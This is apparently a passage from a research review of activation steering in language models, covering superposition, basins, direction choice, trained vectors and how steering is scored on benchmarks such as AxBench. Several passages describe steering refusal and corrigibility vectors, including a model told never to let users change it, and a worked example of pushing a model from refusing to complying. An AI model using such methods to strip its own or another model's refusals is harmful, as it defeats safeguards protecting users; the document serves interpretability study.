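One theory of why plateaus exist starts from superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have coordinates. A space with 4,096 coordinates can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, meaning that each active feature slightly changes the readings of all the others.

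Suppose 100 features are active, each with a strength of 1 and a random direction. In a space of this size, the cosine between two of these directions is typically about 0.016. The 100 contributions partly cancel, so an inactive feature has a false reading of about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. If the next layer computes with these false readings, it passes the errors on and adds new ones.

In theoretical work, this accumulation of errors limited an earlier method for computing with superposed features to a single layer, according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024). That paper presents a method that removes the errors and works at any depth. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also includes an error-correction step in its construction.

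A threshold is a simple form of error correction. If a layer sets every reading below 0.5 to zero, it removes nearly all of the interference in the example. It also removes a steering push that raises an inactive feature to 0.3, but not one that raises it to 0.6. A push in a random direction is even less effective, since a push of length 10 raises each feature's reading by only about 10 × 0.016, or 0.16.

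### A test with mixed directions

The threshold example also implies, testably, that a push split between two features must be longer than a push along one to have any effect. If each feature needs a push of length 0.5, a push of that length halfway between them adds only about 0.35 to each, so both stay below the threshold. The push would have to be 41% longer to reach it. A network that responds only to the overall size of a push would not show this difference.

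In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this error correction in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of them. For each target, they recorded the smallest rotation that changed the second-to-last layer by a set amount. For each pair of directions, they set this amount to half the maximum change that the less effective direction could produce.

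They then fitted the results for each pair with the formula

(x / X)^p + (y / Y)^p = 1

Here x and y are the components of a mixed push along the two directions when the response reaches the set amount, and X and Y are the lengths needed along each direction alone. With p = 2, mixtures are as effective as the pure directions after adjusting for differences between X and Y. With a higher p, mixtures are less effective, and an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a pure push. As p goes to infinity, this factor approaches √2, which is the 41% increase in the threshold example.

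The exponent matters for the theory because a response with p = 2 depends on a matrix with only as many independent directions as the stream has coordinates, so the response cannot make a much larger number of features all more effective than their mixtures. The table shows the average exponents and what they imply for an even mixture.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra length for an even mixture |
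|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vectors | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimized for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 1% |

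The difference-of-means vectors covered 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Their exponent also stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers and with other ways of measuring the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the vectors towards random directions, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from its inputs and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions are known in this network, and the exponent p for them was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values in language models. The low exponents in language models could therefore be due to imperfect directions, though they caution against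 relying on the exact numbers from such a different network.

This is good evidence that the network is more sensitive to certain meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. But the effect is small, far below the 41% that independent thresholds would produce. Random directions also work better than the threshold example suggests. In one version of the artificial network, a random push had to be only about 40% longer than a push along a true feature.

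The test also provides little evidence about how strong steering needs to be. It compares the strengths at which directions reach half of a maximum response, and a curve can reach that halfway point without being flat at the start. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect some other kind of learned robustness. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

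### Basins around real activations

Finlayson and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, mapped these regions in October 2026 by moving activations around a circle. They started with an activation x, chose a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and calculated

h(θ) = x cos θ + ‖x‖ u sin θ

for angles θ all the way round. Every point on this circle has the same length as x. They passed each point through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved per degree, which they call its speed. Where the speed is low, the layers bring neighbouring activations closer together relative to the surroundings. They call such a region a basin and the fast stretch between two basins a barrier.

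In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations lay in basins, with the speed peaking roughly 90° away on either side. A circle through two real activations usually crossed a barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics also lay in basins, but two of them generally shared the same one. When one real pair and one artificial pair were picked at random, the real pair had the higher barrier between 94% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

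The difference appeared only after several layers, which fits the gradual development of plateaus in GPT-2 Large. For some of these experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the context except the start-of-text marker, so attention contributed little. A basin measured this way may have a different shape in the middle of a conversation.

Some evidence also suggests that later layers pull unusual activations back towards normal ones. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths came to change at a rate similar to those of real activations. But activations in quite different parts of the space can grow at the same rate, so this does not show that the artificial ones ended up in a natural region.

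### Steering from one basin to another

If different behaviours have their own basins, steering has to push activations over the barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a difference-of-means vector for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Along this direction, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in separate basins. When they moved only the activation of the first response token to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of the following tokens also fell into that basin.

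Researchers usually add a weaker refusal vector at every token. A single strong push had the same effect here, presumably because later tokens could build on a refusal that had already begun. This also fits the idea that crossing a barrier once matters more than pushing steadily, but one example doesn't establish it.

In the more systematic test, Finlayson and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B from Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek. Each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest.

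The researchers then steered English text towards Chinese, setting the strength in four ways. The untuned version added the vector unchanged. The tuned version multiplied it by the single number that worked best across 1,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. The adaptive version chose a strength for each token so that the stream landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The last version used the best strength for each token, which the researchers could find only by trying many strengths and checking the results.

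The table shows how often the most probable next token was in Chinese or another script, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other websites. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, did not belong to a particular language.

| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other websites | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
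| Tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Best for each token | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On the other websites, non-Chinese output fell by 12.1 percentage points between untuned and adaptive steering, and ordinary tuning accounts for 10.6 of those points. The paper's headline 19% reduction is only the last step, from ordinary tuning to adaptive steering, which lowered the rate from 8.18% to 6.61%. On Wikipedia, the same step reduced it by less than 6%.

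The adaptive method did better on every measure, and its larger gain on unfamiliar text suggests that it generalizes better than a fixed strength. But the slowest point of the basin was often not the best place to steer to. The method closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best strength for each token on the other websites, but only 9% on Wikipedia.

Finlayson and colleagues consider this result evidence that basins play an active role in the computation. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested an adaptive method that ignores the basins, such as turning every token's activation by the same angle. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that part of the gain comes from adjusting the strength for each token. They describe the work as largely exploratory.

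### Do plateaus explain weak steering?

Plateaus differ from adjacent-layer correction. GPT-2 has plateaus but not the correction, and the same seems true of Phi. Plateaus depend mainly on the feed-forward sublayers, whereas Patrawala and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward sublayers together produce the correction. Both develop during training, so a model can have both, and their effects on a steering vector could add up.

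A commenter on the 2024 post argued that plateaus are unsurprising and don't require a theory of superposition. If a model answers the same question correctly after many slightly different prompts, its output can't depend much on the small differences between their activations. Heimersheim replied that this gives a reason to expect plateaus but doesn't explain how the network produces them. The objection still makes plateaus weaker evidence for error correction, because almost any competent model should have them.

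This explanation of weak steering has a problem, because a model that behaves correctly can have a flat response only to differences that don't matter. If it continues angry and calm texts differently, it must respond to the difference between them, even if that difference is a small part of the residual stream. We should therefore expect wide plateaus in random directions and narrower ones along a good steering vector.

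The measurements by Xu and colleagues support this expectation, since the log odds of the target concept had no flat stretch at the start. One of their models was Gemma 2 9B, in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported plateaus after pushes at layer 2. The layer may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues chose layers where steering worked well. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector at an early and a middle layer and measuring the log odds in both cases.

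Plateaus better explain why the required strength varies between inputs. Two activations can lie at different distances from the border of their region, so the same vector may push one across but not the other. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the border would be at a coefficient below 8 for "Who are you?" and between 8 and 11 for the business prompt. Nobody has mapped the regions around those two activations, so this is a guess.

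A threshold also does not easily explain why such a large push had so little effect in that experiment. A feature at its natural strength must be able to cross the threshold, or the model could not use it. Yet a push of 1.7 times the feature's recorded maximum had no obvious effect on the business prompt. If the threshold is half the natural maximum, as in the earlier example, a push of that size stays below it only if the cosine between the SAE's direction and the direction later layers respond to is less than about 0.3.

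## The view that the chosen direction is the wrong one

Steering may need so much strength because the added vector points mostly in the wrong direction. If the later layers respond to movement along some direction u, and the steering vector v has only a small component along u, the user has to add a large multiple of v to move the residual stream far enough along u. The rest of the added vector pushes the stream in directions unrelated to the behaviour. This mismatch would explain both the large amplification and the side effects. It could also explain why pushing the Eiffel Tower feature well above its natural maximum left an answer unchanged.

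### The cost of a poor match

For small pushes, u has an exact definition. Let g be the gradient of the target behaviour's log odds, which lists how fast they rise with each coordinate of the stream. Adding αv then changes the log odds by

α(g · v) = α × ‖g‖ × ‖v‖ × cosine(v, g)

and u is g scaled to length 1. No other direction raises the log odds faster, and a small push at right angles to u does not change them.

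If v has length 1 and its cosine with u is c, adding αv to the residual stream moves it by αc along u and by α√(1 − c²) perpendicular to u. Moving it one unit along u therefore requires α = 1/c.

| Cosine between v and u | Strength needed for one unit along u | Unrelated push that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |

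Random directions in a space with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a vector with a cosine of 0.2 to u can be clearly related to the behaviour even though 96% of its squared length is perpendicular to u. If a push along u with a relative strength of 0.1 were enough to produce the behaviour, this vector would need a relative strength of 0.5, which is about the best setting in the Eiffel Tower experiment. At that strength, the perpendicular part alone would turn the stream by 26°.

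Noise is one cause of a poor match. Suppose each pair of texts differs by 1 unit along u and by 5 units in a random direction that changes from pair to pair. A vector from one pair has a cosine of 1/√26, or about 0.2, with u. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the noise to about 5/√100, or 0.5, and raises the cosine to 0.89. The averaged vector is also much shorter, which fits Bas and Novak's finding that the raw difference shrank as they added examples.

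The calculation explains why the added vector has to be long better than it explains why α has to be high. Without rescaling, a difference-of-means vector's component along u equals the average difference along u between the activations for the two sets of texts. At α = 1, the vector moves the stream along u by that whole difference, however low the cosine is. A low cosine alone therefore cannot explain why Turner and colleagues used α = 10 for their anger vector. The texts' activations would also have to differ too little along u at the positions where the researchers recorded them.

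### Detecting a concept and producing it

More examples do not help if the texts consistently differ in something that has little influence on the output. For example, texts about dogs might differ from other texts in two coordinates. One rises by 4 when the word "dog" has just appeared, and the other rises by 1 when the model is about to write about dogs. The difference-of-means vector is then (4, 1), which a classifier can use to recognize texts about dogs. But if only the second coordinate affects the next token, the vector's cosine with the effective direction u is 1/√17, or about 0.24. A vector along the first coordinate alone could still be used to recognize these texts, but adding it at any strength would not make the model write about dogs.

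SAE features are prone to this problem because researchers usually label them by the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated features that respond to the input from features that affect the output. For each feature, they multiplied its normalized direction by the output matrix W and listed the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then computed two scores:

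- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list.
- The output score measures how likely a listed token becomes under steering.

For the output score, they steered the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the listed token with the best rank, minus the same quantity without steering. They added ten times the activity of the prompt's most active feature, so their multiples are not comparable with Anthropic's. A score near 1 means that a listed token has become almost certain to come next.

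In a test of 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher without using "primary", and at high strength it mostly repeated "school", apparently continuing as if "primary" were the previous word. A feature for "contact" similarly produced "lenses". More strength does not fix such features, because they make the model write what usually follows the concept.

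A layer 22 feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model describe a girl with messy hair. But even this feature had no effect at low strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "hair" endlessly. Choosing a good direction therefore does not remove the need for amplification or stop the output from breaking down when the amplification is too strong.

Arad and colleagues then counted how many listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. A low score may also mean that the list describes a feature badly, even if steering with the feature has a clear effect.

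A test with a judge model avoids this circularity. On the benchmark AxBench, where SAE steering had ranked low, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to AxBench's published scores, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, and some of those concepts may be hard to steer with any method.

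Features in late layers can need strong steering even though output scores there are high. In the larger model in *Look Before You Steer*, the share of features that needed more than the largest coefficient tested rose from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36, even after the study had discarded features that barely changed the output probabilities.

An SAE can also split one concept among several features. If u is an equal mixture of 25 orthogonal features, each has a cosine of 1/√25, or 0.2, with u. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features close to the direction of a probe for the behaviour worked about equally well, so the paper proposes selecting these split features too.

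### Where the activations come from

Difference-of-means vectors depend on which texts the researcher uses and at which tokens they record the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only these choices. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mention things such as cats or coffee, to adopt a style or persona, to refuse, or to give nonsensical but readable answers. They counted an output as a success only if a judge model found that it was readable and showed the intended behaviour.

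The table shows the success rate averaged over the three models, the four kinds of task and several ways of turning activations into a vector.

| Text used to build the vector | Activations taken from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 0.48 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average over all tokens | 0.43 |
| Instruction and question | Average over all tokens | 0.33 |
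| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 0.25 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.22 |
| Answer only | Average over all tokens | 0.20 |

Vectors from answers alone worked worst, even though the answers visibly contain the behaviour. The most successful vectors came from the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the instruction but not yet started to carry it out. Contrastive activation addition uses the activations at an answer letter already in the text, so its closest match is the condition with a success rate of 0.25.

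Ye and colleagues searched for the best layers and strength separately in each condition. The table therefore suggests that extra strength cannot make up for a poor source, though it does not show that better vectors need less strength. If a low cosine only weakened the intended effect, they could have compensated with a higher α. The poor vectors presumably damaged the text before they produced the behaviour, as we would expect if most of their length lay in directions unrelated to it.

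Ye and colleagues also used 16 tasks, such as finding an antonym, to separate preparing a behaviour from having just shown it. After "big", the model has to work out the answer "small", but once "small" is in the text, that work is over. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. In a cheerful answer, by contrast, the model has to keep preparing cheerful words until the end. Ye and colleagues think this is why averages over answers can still work for style.

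To test this explanation, researchers took vectors from texts containing instructions, questions and answers, and removed their component along a direction built from activations just before the behaviour. Steering success fell by 35% to 41%, depending on the model. More than half remained, so the removed direction does not contain everything useful in these vectors.

Activations just before the behaviour also contain unrelated information, such as the topic of the question. Ye and colleagues introduced tail subtraction to remove this information. They first run the model on a prompt that contains an instruction to write about dogs, examples of doing so, and a final question with an unfinished reply that ends in "with my". They then run it on only the question and the unfinished reply, and subtract the second activation from the first. The difference should be mostly the preparation to write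 about dogs.

These are the success rates for vectors built by averaging:

| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting contrasting prompts | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The cosine between the activation before and after tail subtraction was 0.24 in Gemma, 0.52 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. If the subtracted version were u, the original activation would need about four times the strength in Gemma and Qwen, and about twice the strength in Llama. The Gemma and Qwen values are close to the example with a cosine of 0.2, but they apply to vectors without subtraction, which few researchers use.

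The gains do not follow these cosines closely. Ye and colleagues write that Gemma and Qwen gained most from tail subtraction, but in the table Llama gained more than Qwen over either baseline. They also mention that Chen and colleagues, in a 2025 study of a few personality traits, reached a different conclusion about which texts make good sources.

### Vectors trained for an effect

Training is a more direct way to find u, because it can search for a vector that causes the behaviour instead of one that accompanies it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes such a method for mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt that contains the correct final answer earns a reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the steering vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training sets each vector's length as well as its direction,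 so there is no separate α.

Sinii and colleagues trained their single-layer vectors this way. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks when it always picked the most probable token. A vector at layer 15 raised this to 43.9%, close to the 46.0% from training all the weights. Vectors at most other layers reached between 37% and 43%. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the best single vector raised the average from 21.5% to 26.6%, compared with 28.4% for full training.

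The lengths of trained vectors would be decisive evidence. If a trained vector with a relative strength of 0.05 can change a behaviour, steering does not inherently require adding a vector half as long as the residual stream. Dilution, cancellation and plateaus would then matter mainly for poorly chosen directions. But Sinii and colleagues do not report the length of their vectors or of the stream in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, so "small" in the title is not a measurement of relative strength. Training may have made their vectors as long as the amplified ones other researchers use.

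A better test would be to train vectors under a strict limit on relative strength, then compare each with a difference-of-means vector of the same length at the same layer. If only the trained vectors worked, direction would be the main problem, but if both failed below a similar strength, the network would be limiting the effect.

Some results suggest that a good direction is not always enough. In Qwen, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 31.4% and 33.4%, well below the vectors at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalization at the input of layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step largely restored the performance. Shih and colleagues found similar evidence when they copied a natural activation into a single layer and saw almost no effect.

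### What training may find instead

Training may find a vector that exploits a quirk of the model without representing the concept. Adversarial images exploit classifiers in this way. A tiny optimized change to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another, although the picture looks the same to a person.

The last-layer vector in Qwen appears to work partly through such a shortcut. It mostly raised the probability of the word "To" at the start of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues started the unsteered model's answers with "To", accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vector's success is therefore poor evidence about how the model represents mathematical reasoning.

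Vectors at earlier layers instead made Korean, Chinese, Thai and Arabic tokens less likely in the output, on average. Sinii and colleagues suspect these tokens are harmful when the model solves problems in English. Suppressing them could also be a useful correction that has little to do with reasoning.

Trained vectors transferred well between some related models and poorly between others. Vectors trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model gave the Math model only 5% of the gain it got from its own vectors, and vectors trained on the Math model made the Instruct model worse. But the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model got 94% of its usual gain from vectors trained on the base model, so at least some trained directions work with more than one set of weights.

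Any short vector that reliably changes the output, even through a shortcut, would show that the network does not resist all small pushes. For example, the vector might change the opening word, which can have a large effect because the model continues from that word. Such a vector would not show that a small push along the model's own representation of a concept is enough, so the objection matters for that claim.

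There may also be no single right direction. In 2024, Jacob G-W and Alex Turner reported finding more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. The squared cosines between u and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If 800 such vectors match u equally well, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, and would need at least 28 times the strength of a push along u to have the same effect. Either these vectors were very strong relative to their effect, or the model can produce the same behaviour in ways that the formula for small pushes does not capture.

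Sinii and colleagues could not reproduce this pattern for mathematics. They trained three perpendicular vectors at layer 14 and three at layer 15, and accuracy fell with each additional one. The number of effective directions may therefore depend on the behaviour; a model can start writing code in many ways, for example. When a behaviour has many effective directions, a vector's low cosine similarity with one of them does not show that the vector is a poor choice.

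## How steering is scored and compared

Whether a steering vector counts as good depends on how researchers measure its effect. Steering can change a model's multiple-choice scores a lot while its written answers stay the same, and which of two methods scores better can depend on the strengths researchers try. Some of the apparent need for strong steering and apparent differences between models may therefore come from the measurement.

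### Multiple-choice scores

Many studies give the model a question with two lettered answers, one of which matches the behaviour, and calculate

logit difference = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

The logit difference can be computed from one run of the model, without sampling or a judge. It also avoids the softmax, so a steady push on the logits produces a steady change in the score. But it leaves out every token except the two being compared. If steering lowers their logits from 10 and 9 to 4 and 2, the logit difference rises from 1 to 2. But if some third token now has a logit of 6, it outranks both answers, and the model has stopped answering the question.

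Steerability summarizes these measurements in one number. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logit differences at several strengths, or the change in logit difference per unit of α. Tan and colleagues, for example, varied α from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope is a good summary only if the logit difference changes roughly linearly with α. If the logit differences at α = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the slope is zero, although steering changes the model at every strength. An average slope can also hide inputs on which the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

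Even if logits change linearly with the steering strength α, the generated text may not change. Suppose a model strongly prefers to begin its reply to a request with "Sorry", and each unit of α raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "Sorry" by 1. In a multiple-choice version of the request, steering raises the compliant letter's relative logit by the same amount, but that letter starts only 1 logit behind. An α just above 1 therefore makes the compliant letter the most likely answer, while the free-text reply is still most likely to begin with "Sorry".

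| α | Logit difference between the letters | Probability of the compliant letter | Lead of "Sorry" over "Yes" in free text | First word under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 5 | Sorry |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 4 | Sorry |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 3 | Sorry |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 2 | Sorry |

The steerability is 1 and the preferred letter changes, but the written reply still begins with "Sorry".

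Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, found a real case of this kind in Llama 2 7B Chat. They instructed the model never to let users change it, then added a corrigibility vector with α = 2 and asked the model to authorize a more formal tone. The model authorized the change when given lettered options, but when it had no options to choose from, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

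In another example, steering changed the probabilities, but the sampled text did not show it. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked it to choose between a car now and a better one in a year. The model chose to wait. But at the word that decided the answer, "immediate" was as likely as "latter", at 39% each, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 16%. None of these short-term words was among the ten most likely tokens without steering. Another sample would probably have given the opposite answer. Both examples are single samples, so they do not show how often such mismatches occur.

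Pres and colleagues conclude that an evaluation of steering should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include a baseline. They had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. They focused on the prompts where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the intended behaviour.

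Measuring the two continuations separately showed that, on the hardest quarter of the examples, the myopia and corrigibility vectors improved the difference without making the intended behaviour more likely. The myopia vector made the far-sighted continuations less likely, by 0.05 on a rescaled logarithmic scale, but it also made the myopic ones less likely, by 0.02. For the corrigibility vector, the corresponding decreases were 0.04 and 0.01. One limitation, which Pres and colleagues acknowledge, is that Llama 2 might never write the sentences that GPT-4 wrote for it.

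### AxBench

The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a judge model grade the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind that several later studies reuse. It has two tasks. In concept detection, a method must use the model's activations to detect whether a text contains a concept. In model steering, the method must make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

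The concepts are the published labels of SAE features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues tested two layers of each model and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. Methods that need examples used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it.

For steering, the judge gives each answer the three grades from 0 to 2 that the Eiffel Tower project later borrowed, for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

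overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method cannot make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. But the average across answers doesn't show why a method fails. A method that steers a quarter of the answers perfectly averages 0.5 whether it leaves the rest unchanged or turns them into gibberish.

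The table shows results averaged over the tested layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
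| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Any answer with no zero grade scores between 1 and 2, so the average of 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors means that only 12% to 24% of their answers had no zero grade. For prompting, the share is 45% to 89%.

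Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method but barely steered the model. This fits the view that a direction can accompany a concept without causing it. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result for SAEs to the feature labels. An automated system wrote these labels, and they often name a single word when the feature might represent something broader. A feature can therefore fail the test either because steering does not work or because its label is wrong.

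### What the judge model grades

The three grades are narrower than their names suggest. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompts for the judge, GPT-4o mini. For the concept grade, the judge must ignore grammar and coherence. For the instruction grade, it considers only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, even if uninformative. For the fluency grade, it ignores relevance and completeness. A fluent paragraph that mentions the concept, stays on topic and gives false information can therefore receive full marks.

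Judges also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues report that AxBench checked its judge with five people, who each graded 30 steered answers. Their grades had a correlation of 0.57 with one another's and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge thus agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but a correlation of 0.58 means that one set of grades accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other.

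AxBench averages over 2,500 answers per method at each layer, so random errors of this size matter little. Errors that favour one method or depend on the concept would matter. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found several steered answers that clearly matched the concept or a closely related one but received a concept grade of 0. They also ran a small trial with Danish students, who graded some aspects more generously than the judge. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured a particular method, but it was too small to rule this out.

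### Results on the benchmark in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They relabeled features by comparing when each one was active with the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features with low output scores, a measure from Arad and colleagues, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum and layer. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

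This is good evidence that labels matter, because the same judge and scoring formula produced much higher grades. It does not show that SAEs would match LoRA on AxBench's own concepts, because the selection kept concepts that a feature represented well, and LoRA was scored on a different list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automated label.

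Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained interventions to imitate how a prompt changes the model's activations. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so their A-PSR method calculates a separate strength for each token and acts at every layer. These are the scores with the original AxBench concepts for layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
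|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates vectors from descriptions | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One fixed vector trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

In the larger model, adding a fixed vector at a single layer scored almost three times as high when the vector was trained as when it was computed as a difference of means. Both vectors are added with the same formula, so much of the weakness of difference-of-means steering in that model must come from the vector itself. The trained vector's advantage was smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model.

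A-PSR beat prompting because its answers expressed the concepts more strongly, but in the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two models using eleven measures of side effects, including effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmful requests. The next table shows some of their results for the smaller model, as changes from the unsteered model on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

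| Method | Gain in concept grade | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average across the eleven measures. The average depends on how much weight each measure gets, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. This result held in more than 99.8% of them, and in 89% to 92% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

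The result shows a trade-off, since a user who wants the concept expressed as strongly as possible may still choose steering and accept the damage. It covers only two models, both from 2024.

Some general-ability tests can also miss damage that builds up over a long answer. Yang and colleagues scored knowledge, bias and truthfulness by comparing the logits of the possible answers, but had the model write out its solutions to mathematics problems. With the first method, a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph might still rank the right letter first. Some weak interventions improved exam scores. The improvement disappeared or reversed when the researchers steered in the opposite direction, so it apparently came from the content of the vector and not from the disturbance itself.

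### How the choice of strength shapes a comparison

Using the same α for every model can make models seem to differ in how they respond to steering when they don't. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 in model A and 100 in model B, and both models show the behaviour at relative strengths from 50% to 100% and write gibberish above that. Adding a vector of length 20 gives a relative strength of 200% in A and 20% in B, so A writes gibberish and B doesn't show the behaviour.

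| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 10 | 100 |
| Relative strength of a push of length 20 | 200% | 20% |
| Angle by which a push at right angles turns the stream | 63° | 11° |
| Length of push that works | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 |

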